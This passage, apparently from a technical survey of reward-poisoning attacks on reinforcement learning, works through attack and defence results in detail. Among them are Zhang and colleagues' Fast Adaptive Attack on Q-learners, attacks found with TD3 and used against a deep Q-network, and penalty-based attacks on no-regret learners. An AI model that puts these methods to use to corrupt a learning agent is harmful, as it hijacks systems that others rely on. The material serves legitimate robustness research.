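| World | Cost, 2-norm | Recorded rewards, 2-norm | Cost, 1-norm | Recorded rewards, 1-norm | Rewards altered under the 1-norm |
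|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a shortcut | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 5.44 | 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

The attacks are small compared with the total recorded rewards, but this comparison somewhat understates their size because the total includes many rewards that have little influence on the choice between the two policies. The grid data also contained exactly one record of every state-action pair, which is more even coverage than a real data set would have.

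### Working back to the true rewards

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible also gives the defender information about the true rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic use this in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent knows the transition probabilities and sees the false rewards but not the true ones. The agent can identify the target policy by solving for the best policy under the false rewards. If it also knows that the attacker minimised the sum of squared changes, it can work out which true rewards could have led to the false ones.

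In the two-action world, the agent observes rewards of 0.89 for A and 0.91 for B. The smallest attack with a margin of 0.02 lowers A's reward and raises B's by the same amount, so the true rewards must be 0.89 + x and 0.91 − x for some x ≥ 0. The agent can't determine x, but the true rewards must add up to 1.80.

If the agent chooses B with probability q, its average true reward is

0.89 + 0.02q + x(1 − 2q).

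When q is above one half, a large enough x makes this as low as one likes. When q is one half or less, the worst case is x = 0 (no attack), and the average reward is then at least 0.89 + 0.02q. The worst case is therefore best at q = 1/2, where the agent earns 0.90 per step whatever x is. Over an infinite run this is worth 9, compared with 10 for always choosing A and 8 for the target policy, so the defence recovers half of the reward the attack would have taken away.

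With more actions, the agent looks for ties for the second-highest reward. In one of the paper's examples, which has a single state and seven actions, the attacker wants an action with reward 3 to beat the best action, whose reward is 10, by a margin of 1. The smallest attack that does this raises the target action's reward from 3 to 8 and lowers two others, from 10 and 9, to 7. Both rivals are then exactly 1 below the target, because lowering them further would make the change larger without helping the attacker. The defence policy picks each of these three actions a third of the time and earns an average of 22/3, or about 7.3, in original rewards. The agent therefore loses about 2.7 per step compared with the best action, instead of the 7 it would lose by always taking the target action.

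### The defender's optimisation problem

In worlds with several states, Banihashem and colleagues measure policies by their score, which is the expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. The attacker must make the target policy's score exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least m. Checking the policies that differ from the target in only one state is enough. This margin differs slightly from the one Ma and colleagues use because it also depends on how often the agent visits the state where the policies differ. If a policy never visits a state, its action there has no effect on its score, so the proofs assume that every policy visits every state.

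The defender wants the policy with the best worst-case score:

maximise over policies π the minimum, over all true rewards that a cheapest attack could have turned into r̃, of the true score of π.

Let ψ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The score is the sum of ψ(s, a) times the reward. Call a pair (s, a) suspicious if switching from the target action to a in state s lowers the false score by exactly m. Then the true rewards must have the form

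r = r̃ + Σ c(s, a) [ψ_(s, a) − ψ†],

where the sum runs over suspicious pairs and no c(s, a) is negative. Here ψ† is the table of time shares for the target policy, and ψ_(s, a) is the same table after that single switch. In the two-action world the bracket is +1 for A and −1 for B, and c is the x from before.

The defender doesn't know how large the numbers c are. If a policy's time shares, multiplied entry by entry with one of the brackets, have a negative sum, a large enough c can make its true score arbitrarily bad. If none of these sums is negative, the worst case is that every c is zero. The defender can therefore solve

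maximise Σ ψ(s, a) r̃(s, a)

subject to Σ ψ(s, a) [ψ_(s′, a′)(s, a) − ψ†(s, a)] ≥ 0 for every suspicious pair (s′, a′),

where the sums run over all s and a, and ψ must be a table that some policy can produce. This is a linear program. In each state, the agent then takes actions in proportion to their entries in ψ. On a laptop, computing the defence for a chain of 100 states took 1.83 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the attack.

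The main theorem guarantees that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the false rewards, which the agent can compute. No other policy has a better worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the defence will always beat the target policy. The 2021 version of the paper bounds the defence's loss when actions have little effect on where the agent goes next. When they have no effect, the defence roughly halves the loss, as in the two-action world. The 2021 version also shows that when a condition on the time shares fails, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some true rewards.

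### Tests of the defence

In a chain of four states with γ = 0.99, the optimal policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards and the attacker's target policy scored −0.42. The defence's policy scored 0.03, which matched the score guaranteed from the false rewards. It randomised between actions in only one of the four states.

Banihashem and colleagues also tested a navigation task with nine states and a version of Ma and colleagues' grid world in which each move failed 10% of the time. The target policy scored −0.26 in the navigation task, where the optimal score was 0.45, and −1.75 in the grid world, where the optimal score was −0.70. The defence did much better than the target policy in both, as long as its assumed margin was not too small.

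Noise is a problem because the defence relies on exact ties. The researchers added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and averaged 100 runs at each noise level. The defence still beat the target policy, whether the noise came before or after the attack. Noise after the attack did more harm because it broke the ties and hid suspicious pairs. Counting near-ties of up to 0.1 as suspicious helped, but without noise it could lower the score by including pairs the attacker had not touched.

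### If the attacker spends more than necessary

An attacker can also break ties by changing a reward more than necessary. In the seven-action example, lowering the best action to 6.9 instead of 7 increases the size of the attack by less than 1%. Only the action with a true reward of 9 is now exactly 1 below the target, so the strict version of the defence mixes just that action and the target. This mixture appears to earn 7.5 under the false rewards but really earns 6, so the guarantee fails. A wider tolerance would catch this change, but an attacker who knew the tolerance could exceed it.

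The attacker may also minimise something other than the sum of squared changes. Suppose that in the two-action world it minimises the sum of absolute changes (the 1-norm) and adds the whole 0.22 to B's reward. The agent then sees 1 for A and 1.02 for B. If it assumes that the attacker minimises squared changes, it mixes the two actions equally and expects at least 1.01, but it earns 0.90. A defender who knows that the attacker uses the 1-norm can still compute an optimal defence, which here never chooses B.

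If the defender knows only that the attacker minimises some p-norm of the change in rewards, with finite p, a weaker guarantee still holds. Such an attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action, because leaving that reward alone would be a smaller change and would work just as well. A policy that avoids the target action in every state therefore has a true score at least as high as its false one. In the two-action world, this policy always chooses A, which guarantees a score of at least 0.89 and actually earns 1. In larger worlds it can be a poor choice, because the target policy often chooses the same action as the optimal policy in most states. Finding the best defence under this uncertainty is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

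With p = ∞, the defender can guarantee nothing in some worlds. An attacker who cares only about the largest change can alter every other reward by up to that amount without penalty, which destroys information about the true values. If the defender can't rule out an attacker who is indifferent to the size of the changes, any true rewards are possible and no policy has a guaranteed score.

### If the defender misjudges the margin

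The agent may not know the attacker's margin m, but it can assume an upper limit on it. It then finds the smallest gap in score between the target policy and any policy that differs from it in one state. If an attacker changed the rewards as little as possible to produce the target policy, this gap equals m exactly. So after such an attack, the agent arrives at the same policy as if it had known m, even if it set the limit too high.

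The defense can do harm when there has been no attack. If the true rewards are 0.89 and 0.91 and the limit is 0.02 or more, the agent still mixes A and B equally and loses 0.01 per step with no benefit. If the limit is too low, the agent treats the corrupted rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy, so the defense gives no protection.

An attacker who can guess the defender's limit on the margin can exceed it. Suppose the defender in the two-action world assumes a margin of at most 0.1. If the attacker uses a margin of 0.12, each reward must change by 0.16 instead of 0.11. The total change is about 45% larger in the 2-norm, and the agent chooses B every time. Banihashem and colleagues point out that each side should consider the other's choice when picking its number, but they leave the analysis of that game to future work.

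## Attacks that react to the learner's current value estimates

The attackers described so far choose their false rewards before learning starts. An attacker who can track the learner's Q-table can instead change a reward only when that helps, and only by as much as needed. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) gives a simple example in which the learner controls a wireless network and the attacker flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it whenever the learner's estimated value rises above a threshold.

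In the two-action world, action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.8, and γ = 0.9. A sign-flipping attacker with a threshold of 5 would let both value estimates climb to about 5 and push each one back down whenever it rose higher. Both estimates would then stay near 5 and no longer indicate which action is better.

That attacker only wants to do damage. Zhang, Ma and colleagues study attackers who want the learner to adopt a target policy. They ask how large the per-step bound Δ must be for such an attack to work and how quickly it can succeed.

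### What the attacker minimises

Zhang and colleagues call the states in which the attacker has a preference target states. The Q-table agrees with the target policy if, in every target state, the best acceptable action has a strictly higher estimate than every unacceptable one. They minimise the attack cost J, which is the expected number of steps at which the table disagrees with the target policy, and an attack is feasible if J is finite.

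J depends only on the Q-table, so a random exploratory action that violates the target policy does not add to J. But a wrong ranking of actions in even one remote target state adds to J at every step until the learner visits that state and the attacker can correct the ranking.

### How far changing rewards can push the estimates

Huang and Zhu's convergence proof doesn't cover these attacks, because the false rewards may never settle and so may not define a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the learner's table between the tables of two hypothetical learners, which start from the same table, use the same step sizes and experience the same states and actions as the real learner. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ.

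Suppose that at some step every entry in the upper learner's table is at least as high as the real learner's. The real learner's next update is

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

The upper learner computes the same expression with its own table and with Δ in place of δ. None of its terms is smaller than the real learner's, and the weights α and 1 − α are never negative, so its new entry is also at least as high as the real learner's. The tables start equal, so this order holds at every step, however the attacker chooses δ. By the same argument, the lower learner's table stays at or below the real one.

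The upper learner's rewards are consistent, so its table converges. Adding Δ to every reward adds Δ/(1 − γ) to every value, so the limit is Q* + Δ/(1 − γ). The lower learner's table converges to Q* − Δ/(1 − γ). The real table therefore stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q*, up to an error that vanishes over time. With Δ = 0.05 in the two-action world, the estimate for A ends up between 9.5 and 10.5. The attacker can keep it moving within that band forever, so it need not converge.

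The argument behind Huang and Zhu's robust region therefore applies to adaptive attacks as well, and it gives two thresholds:

Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best and second-best action in Q*,

Δ2 = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, over the target states, between the best action and the best acceptable action in Q*.

If Δ is below Δ1, the learner ends up with the optimal policy whatever the attacker does. If Δ is below Δ2, the radius of the robust region, the attacker can't make the target policy last, though it may still prevent the learner from settling on the optimal one.

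The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose two actions in one state differ in value by 0.02, while the target policy requires an action in another state that is worse by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, Δ1 is 0.001 and Δ2 is 0.01. An attacker with Δ = 0.005 certainly can't install the target policy but might be able to change which of the two nearly equal actions the learner prefers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that there are wide gaps in value between the best actions and the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen every gap tenfold, but this protects the learner only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

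### A fixed attack above a third threshold

Zhang and colleagues also construct a fixed attack that is guaranteed to work if Δ is large enough. It uses the same kind of shift as Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the cost of an attack. In every target state, the attacker raises the Q* values of the acceptable actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the others by the same amount, which changes no reward by more than Δ. The acceptable actions come out ahead if Δ exceeds

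Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap, over the target states, between the best action and the best acceptable action in Q*.

With Δ = 0.2 in the two-action world, the attacker targets Q-values of about 9.895 for A and 9.905 for B. The false rewards are then about 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B.

Zhang and colleagues show that the cost is finite by adapting Even-Dar and Mansour's result on how fast Q-learning converges. The rate depends on the covering number L, a bound on how many steps the learner needs, from any starting point, to try every state-action pair. The probability that the Q-table is still too far from its limit after T steps is at most a constant times exp(−√T / L^(5/2)). Summing this bound over all T shows that the cost is at most a constant times L⁵. The constant depends on how clearly the false rewards favour the target policy, so an attack that barely exceeds the threshold may take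 much longer.

### The Fast Adaptive Attack

An adaptive attacker can correct a ranking much faster. If the learner takes the action the attacker wants in the current state, the attacker raises the reward just enough for that action's new estimate to exceed the others by a small margin. If the learner takes another action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough for that action's estimate to fall below the wanted action's. In both cases, the size of the change is the distance by which the estimate would miss its target after an honest update, divided by the step size α.

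Suppose the two-action learner has already learned the true values, 10 and 9.8, and takes action A. The attacker must lower A's estimate from 10 to just below 9.8. With α = 0.9, subtracting slightly more than 0.22 from the reward makes the learner prefer B after one step. With α = 0.1, the attacker would have to subtract more than 2. Afterwards, the attacker must also add about 0.18 whenever the learner takes B, because B's estimate would otherwise fall back. J doesn't include these later changes.

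When there are several target states, the attacker also has to get the learner to visit them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except at the left end, where it should keep walking into the wall. If the attacker rewards the target actions from the start, the learner keeps moving right and rarely sees the left end, which it would never reach without random exploration.

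The Fast Adaptive Attack solves this by temporarily teaching the learner a route:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by how long they take to reach from the start, farthest first.
2. It picks the first state in this ranking where the table still disagrees with the target, and computes the quickest route there.
3. At each step, it adjusts the reward so that the learner prefers the next action along this route. In the target states it has already corrected, it preserves the target action instead.
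4. Once the learner reaches the chosen state and adopts the target action there, the attacker moves on to the next one.

The order matters because correcting one state can make another harder to reach. If the attacker first taught the learner to move right from the second state on the left, the learner could reach the left end only by a random action. The attacker avoids this by starting at the left end.

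For k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that

J ≤ [ |A| / (1 − exploration rate) ] × [ k |S| H + (|A| / exploration rate)^k D ],

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and H is the maximum length of an episode. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the learner follows the quickest route apart from its random actions.

The factor in front is the average number of visits that may be needed to correct a ranking in one state. The first term in the second bracket covers teaching the routes, since an episode that passes through an untaught state wastes at most H steps. The second term covers the travel. Its exponent is k because the proof allows for every corrected state sending the learner the wrong way, so that only one particular random action gets it past. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional target state multiplies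 this term by 20. The proof holds for any ordering of the target states, so the bound is no tighter when the attack starts with the farthest.

In grid worlds, D grows no faster than |S|², because even a random walk reaches any cell in about that time. If episodes are no longer than a multiple of |S| and k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|, the bound is polynomial in |S|, though its degree can be high. With four actions, an exploration rate of 0.1 and k equal to the natural logarithm of |S|, the exponential factor alone is about |S|^3.7.

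The bound assumes that Δ is large enough to allow every change the attack requires. The smallest such Δ is the fourth threshold, Δ4, which has no formula and must be found by simulation.

| Threshold | Meaning | Two-action world | Five-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | Below it, the learner ends up with the optimal policy | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| Δ2 | Below it, no attack can make the target policy last | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
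| Δ3 | Above it, the constructed fixed attack works | 0.19 | 0.132 |
| Δ4 | Above it, the bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack applies | Depends on the step size | 1 |

### Attacks on the chain

In the experiments, the learner's Q-table started at zero, with an exploration rate of 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a constant step size of 0.9. The smallest action gap in the chain is at the left end, where moving right is worth 0.385 and walking into the wall once before moving right is worth 0.247. The target policy requires the worse action only in that state, so Δ1 and Δ2 are equal.

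Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps and averaged the number of steps it needed. The fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 needed 9,430 steps, the Fast Adaptive Attack with Δ = 1 needed 30.4, and a version of the Fast Adaptive Attack refined by deep reinforcement learning needed 13.

The fixed attack is slow mainly because the learner has to reach the left end by chance. A recursion in the paper describes a learner that starts next to the goal and already moves right except when it explores. It moves left with probability 0.05, so it needs 20 steps on average to get one state to the left, 400 more to get to the next, and another 7,620 to reach the left end. That adds up to 8,040 steps, close to the measured cost. Each additional state multiplies the time by about 19. (The closed formula printed in the paper gives a smaller number but grows at the same rate.)

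The comparison between 9,430 and 30.4 isn't quite fair, since the adaptive attacker could also make changes five times as large. A second experiment gave all attackers the same limit, Δ = 2, and used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states. The cost of the best fixed attack found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. But on the five-state chain, the adaptive attacks lost their advantage as Δ fell, and at Δ = 0.1 they did no better than the fixed ones, since an attacker limited to small changes gains little from knowing exactly when a large one would help.

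### The thresholds are not tight

The theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed between Δ2 and Δ3. In the two-action world, this range runs from 0.01 to 0.19, but a fixed attack works just above 0.1. The construction behind Δ3 needs more because it splits the change evenly between the Q-values. At the threshold, it raises B's reward by 0.19 and lowers A's by only 0.01.

An adaptive attack can't succeed with Δ below 0.1 either. If the learner prefers B permanently, B's estimate can't stay above (0.8 + Δ)/0.1 = 8 + 10Δ, the value of choosing B forever with the largest allowed bonus. The lower of the two imaginary learners shows that A's estimate can't stay below 10 − 10Δ. B can therefore stay ahead only if Δ is at least 0.1. Watching the Q-table can still make the attack faster in this world.

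The same reasoning gives a threshold for the chain if episodes end only at the goal. Walking into the wall forever gives a reward of −0.1 per step and has a value of −1, which the attacker can raise to at most −1 + 10Δ. The four moves from the left end to the goal have a value of 0.385, which the attacker can lower to 0.385 − 3.44Δ. The two values are equal at Δ ≈ 0.103. Below that, no attack can keep the learner on the target policy permanently, and just above it a fixed attack can. Δ2 is therefore about 15 times too low as a guarantee, while Δ3 is only moderately too high.

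This also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that all the attacks were feasible even at Δ = 0.1, which they based on costs far below 100,000. At Δ = 0.1, walking into the wall is worth at most 0 and heading for the goal at least 0.041, so over an endless run the learner keeps discovering that heading for the goal is better. The cost can still be low over 100,000 steps because the learner visits the left end so rarely that it can keep a wrong ranking there for a long time.

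### Are fixed attacks always slow and adaptive ones always fast?

The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps one fixed attack needs. This doesn't support the claim in the abstract that fixed attacks require exponentially many steps, which would need a lower bound that holds for every fixed attack.

For examples of slow exploration, Zhang and colleagues cite *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which describes a "combination lock". The learner gets a reward only after choosing the right action many times in a row, and all its estimates stay at zero until it first succeeds. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, a learner that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess the whole sequence at once. But this difficulty comes from the lock's true rewards, and a fixed attacker could guide the learner through the sequence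 by giving a small reward for each right action.

The chain is better evidence because its target policy draws the learner away from the state it still has to learn about. But the recursion assumes that the learner already follows that policy, and fixed false rewards can affect exploration before then. For example, if the table starts at zero and every reward is negative, the learner prefers actions it hasn't tried yet. The measurements suggest exponential growth for the fixed attacks that deep reinforcement learning found, but a faster fixed attack may exist.

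The polynomial bound for adaptive attacks requires few target states. The chain experiments don't meet this condition because the attacker specifies an action in every state before the goal. The number of target states, k, therefore grows with the length of the chain and the bound becomes exponential, although the measured cost grew only linearly.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, largely explain this. They study a helpful teacher, but the task is the same: the teacher sees the Q-table and chooses rewards to make the learner adopt a given policy. Their method arranges the states in a tree of shortest routes from the start and teaches each state only after all the states beyond it. A finished state then never lies on a route that the teacher still needs. The expected time is at most on the order of

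|S| |A| H × [ 1 / (p (1 − exploration rate)) ]^d,

where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability and d is the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach. The number of target states no longer appears in the exponent.

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case even the best adaptive attacker needs time that grows exponentially with d. The hard case is a corridor in which each correct move succeeds only with probability p, and any failure wastes the rest of the episode. With p = 0.5, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a corridor of ten moves, the learner reaches the end about once in 2,900 episodes. If correct moves always succeed, it reaches the end about once in 3. Adaptive attacks are therefore fast in environments where the attacker can steer the learner reliably.

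These results assume that the teacher can give rewards of any size, and they measure time only until the learner first adopts the policy. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues leave the case of bounded rewards open.

### The learner's step size

The band around Q* and the fixed attack's guarantee are both derived for step sizes that shrink over time, but the experiments used a constant step size of 0.9. This makes little difference for Δ1 and Δ2 because moves and rewards in the chain are not random. With no noise to average out, the two imaginary learners converge even with a constant step size.

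The speed of the adaptive attacks, however, depends on the learner's step size. At a step size of 0.9, a single update replaces nine tenths of the old estimate, which is ideal for an attacker who wants to reverse a ranking in one step. Once the estimates have settled, the same reversal at a step size of 0.1 takes a reward change about nine times as large. If the step size shrinks towards zero, no finite Δ4 exists in general, because the learner may first reach a target state so late that the required change exceeds any limit. The attacker then has a strong reason to act early. The value Δ4 = 1 and the cost of 30.4 therefore apply to a learner with a constant step size.

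### The attack as a decision problem

The Fast Adaptive Attack was designed to be easy to analyse and is not guaranteed to be the fastest attack. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacker's task as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the learner's current state, action, next state, true reward and entire Q-table, and the action is the change δ to the reward. The learner's update rule and the environment determine the next state. The attacker can then use reinforcement learning to find a good attack.

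They used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The attack cost is hard to optimise directly because each step counts as either 0 or 1, so nearly successful attacks get no credit. They replaced it with a cost summed over the target states. Each state contributes the value of the best unacceptable action minus that of the best acceptable one, plus a margin, or zero if the result is negative. An attack that minimises this sum need not minimise the number of steps counted in the original cost.

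TD3 on its own never achieved all the target actions. It failed on chains of 6 and 12 states and for both target policies in a 10 × 10 grid world. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its random exploration rarely brought the learner to the remote target states, so it learned to correct the learner's actions only in the target states the learner often visits. TD3 did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned adjustments to that attack.

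The TD3 refinement helped more for one target policy than for the other. In both versions of the grid world, the target actions lead from one target state to the next, and the Fast Adaptive Attack starts with the top left corner, the farthest state. For one target policy, the sequence begins at that corner, so the learner then passes through the remaining target states on its own, and TD3 could improve little on the attack. For the other, the corner is in the middle of the sequence, and the refined attack needed about 500 steps instead of about 1,000.

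These attacks require a lot of preparation. TD3 trained for five million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each) to find attacks that succeed in tens or hundreds of steps. So an attacker would need an accurate simulation of both the environment and the learner.

The approach also works on learners that don't store Q-values in a table. In one test, the victim was a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, already trained to balance a pole on a cart. The attack found by TD3 ruined its performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. To keep the attacker's problem manageable, the researchers froze all but the network's last layer.

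### When an optimal attack is easy to compute

Finding the fastest attack on a learner may be computationally intractable in general. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard for a teacher who can also choose among the possible next states. They prove this by reducing the travelling salesman problem to a teaching problem in which the teacher must find the shortest route through all the states that need correcting.

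The problem is much easier if the victim no longer learns. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider a victim with a fixed policy and an attacker who can alter the true state or the victim's observation, action or reward, within given limits. They split each step into four moments, one for each kind of attack, and show that the attacker again faces a Markov decision process. They call it a "meta-MDP" because it is built on the victim's own decision process, and the term is unrelated to meta-learning.

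Every Markov decision process of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the attacker has an optimal attack of this form. No other attack within the limits gives the attacker a higher expected return. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, or the attacker doesn't alter rewards, standard planning methods find such an attack in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

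This result is nearly trivial for reward corruption alone, because a fixed policy ignores the rewards it receives. A false reward affects neither the victim's next action nor the next state, so the attacker can report whichever permitted reward it prefers at each step. The other kinds of attack do change what happens. In a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells, the victim earned 3 without an attack. Optimal attacks on its observations and actions reduced this to −100 and −160, respectively, even though the attacker could intervene only in two unmonitored areas. A defence policy that avoided those areas still earned 3.

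McMahan and colleagues extend the result to victims that remember a finite amount of past experience, but this does not guarantee that an optimal attack on Q-learning can be computed efficiently. The attacker's decision process needs a separate state for every possible content of the victim's memory, and a Q-table with ten entries, each rounded to one of 100 levels, has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible contents. The computation is polynomial only in the size of an explicit list of what the victim does for each possible memory, and for a Q-learner the length of that list is exponential in the number of table entries.

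### Attackers that adapt to a defence

Some papers use "adaptive" for attackers who react to a defender between rounds of training. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study a game in which each round the attacker picks a parameter and corrupts the whole reward function, while the defender picks its own parameter and computes a policy from the corrupted rewards. The defender's parameter might be the attack margin it assumes. Banihashem and colleagues did not analyse how to choose that margin. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's parameter and policy, and the defender learns how well that policy scored under the true rewards.

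The defender can treat each parameter as an option to try and gradually favour those that have worked well. Nika and colleagues show that its total shortfall over T rounds, compared with the best single parameter in hindsight, then grows on the order of √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. No defender can achieve a better rate if an adversary also chooses the true rewards. If a defender ignores the corrupted rewards or the structure of the attack, its shortfall can grow in proportion to T against an attacker that learns the defender's behaviour.

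## Attacks on learners whose algorithm the attacker does not know

The Fast Adaptive Attack requires an attacker to see the learner's Q-table or know the learning algorithm well enough to reconstruct the table. A seller who posts fake purchases on a shopping site cannot see the table and usually knows little about how the site ranks products. Such an attacker can still install a target policy if the victim is a no-regret learner, because a learner that reliably avoids bad actions also avoids actions that the attacker makes look bad.

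### Why an efficient learner is cheap to attack

In the two-action world, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.8. Suppose the attacker reports 0.7 whenever the learner chooses A and leaves B's reward unchanged. Each choice of A now appears to give 0.1 less than B would. The sum of these apparent losses is the learner's regret, which for many algorithms grows no faster than about √T over T steps. If the regret is at most √T, the learner chooses A at most √T / 0.1 = 10√T times, and the attacker changes the reward by 0.3 each time.

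Over 10,000 steps, that is at most 1,000 choices of A and a total cost of 300. Over a million steps, it is at most 10,000 choices and a total cost of 3,000, so the bound on the cost per step falls from 0.03 to 0.003. The calculation depends on the algorithm only through its regret.

The smallest change to recorded data, in Ma and colleagues' sense, would split the 0.3 evenly and raise B's reward by 0.15. But against a learner that is still acting, the attacker would have to add that 0.15 whenever the learner chose B, which after a successful attack is nearly always. These changes would total about 150,000 over a million steps. An attacker who wants the total to grow more slowly than the number of steps should therefore leave the target actions' rewards unchanged and lower only the others.

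Q-learning with a constant exploration rate is not a no-regret learner, so the attack still works on it, but the attack cost grows in proportion to the number of steps. At an exploration rate of 0.1, that cost is at least 15,000 over a million steps. Versions of Q-learning that favour rarely tried actions, but less so as they gain experience, can meet the no-regret condition.

### The smallest penalties that spare the target policy

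Rakhsha and colleagues develop this idea in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a formula in their own 2020 work, which assumes a known environment. As in Banihashem and colleagues' setting, the attacker wants the target policy's score (its discounted return times 1 − γ) to exceed every other deterministic policy's by at least m. For each action a other than the target action in state s, the attacker subtracts

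penalty(s, a) = max { 0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + m / μ(s, a) }

from the reward. Here V† and Q† are the values of following the target policy under the true rewards, with Q† allowing for one departure at the start. μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time spent in s by a policy that takes a there and follows the target elsewhere.

The learner would gain Q† − V† from a single departure, so subtracting this difference removes the incentive to depart. The last term adds the margin. In the two-action world, V† is 8 and Q†(A) is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so a margin of 0.1 requires a penalty of 0.3, as above. Penalties can be much larger in states the learner rarely visits. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a state, the same margin of 0.1 adds 10 to the penalty there.

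Any other set of penalties that achieves the margin without changing the rewards of the target actions is at least as large for every state and action, so this solution is optimal whichever norm the attacker uses. It minimises the size of each penalty, but the total penalty also depends on how often the learner incurs one. In the two-action example, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.4 would double the penalty to 0.6 but reduce the maximum number of times the learner chooses A from 10√T to 2.5√T, which would halve the bound on the total penalty. This assumes that the regret stays at √T, but regret guarantees usually get weaker as the range of rewards widens.

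### Using the first victims to explore

The formula requires the transition probabilities and the true rewards. To attack an unknown environment, Rakhsha and colleagues assume a sequence of L learners that each spend T steps in the same environment, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a user. The attacker sees the learners' states, actions and true rewards but not their algorithms. It gives up on the first few learners and uses them to gather data.

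During this exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. All policies are then equally good, but the learner can't know this without trying every action in every state. If it rarely tried action a in state s, it would see nearly the same data whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. Any policy it settled on would be wrong in one of those cases, which contradicts the assumption that it reliably finds good policies. The proof uses this contradiction to derive a minimum number of visits to each state-action pair. A learner with a stricter accuracy guarantee has to make more visits, so it gives the attacker more data.

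The theorem applies only to quite capable learners. Within T steps, each must find a policy whose return is within α of the best, with a failure probability of at most β. α must be less than about 0.35 times the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, and the theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state. β must be less than 1/(8|S||A|), so with ten states and four actions, each learner must succeed with a probability above 99.6%. The attacker doesn't need to know α or β.

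After each learner, the attacker updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, along with error margins that shrink as 1/√n after n visits to a state-action pair. It then computes penalties that would work in every environment consistent with the data by putting the highest plausible value of Q† and the lowest plausible values of V† and μ into the formula. Once these penalties are guaranteed to exceed the ideal ones by no more than a chosen slack, the attacker stops exploring and uses the same fixed attack on every remaining learner.

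The attacker's cost is the average change in reward per step, plus a charge λ for each step at which a learner departs from the target policy. With high probability, this cost is at most

(k₀ / L) × (largest reward + noise allowance + 1 + λ) + (largest ideal penalty + λ + slack) × N(T) / T.

Here k₀ bounds the number of learners the attacker uses for exploration, and N(T) bounds the number of clearly suboptimal actions each learner takes. For a no-regret learner, N(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. The first term goes to zero as L grows, because k₀ increases only as the logarithm of L. If k₀ were 20 for 100 learners, the attacker might use a fifth of them for exploration. For 10,000 learners, k₀ would be about 40, or 0.4% of them.

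A smaller slack reduces the corruption needed in the later attack but lengthens the exploration phase. The bound on the number of learners can grow with the inverse square of the slack and the inverse fourth power of 1 − γ, so k₀ can be very large when γ is close to 1. An attacker who has already watched enough unattacked learners can skip the exploration phase.

The guarantee is of little use against a single learner because exploration uses up whole learners. With L = 1, the attacker would falsify every reward and never begin the second phase, the attack itself. Rakhsha and colleagues call their method near-optimal because its attack cost in that phase is close to that of the best penalties for a known environment. The main paper supports this claim with proofs and contains no experiments.

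### Attacking a single learner

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the exploration phase by not estimating transition probabilities at all. Their learner acts for T episodes of H steps each, with no discounting. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner takes the target action. When the learner takes another action at step h, the attacker assumes the worst about the target policy's future and the best about the alternative's. It reports

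low(target) − m + (H − h) × (lowest low − highest high),

where low and high are the ends of the attacker's confidence interval for an average reward. The last bracket compares the smallest lower end with the largest upper end over all states and actions. The wrong action looks worse than the target action wherever it leads.

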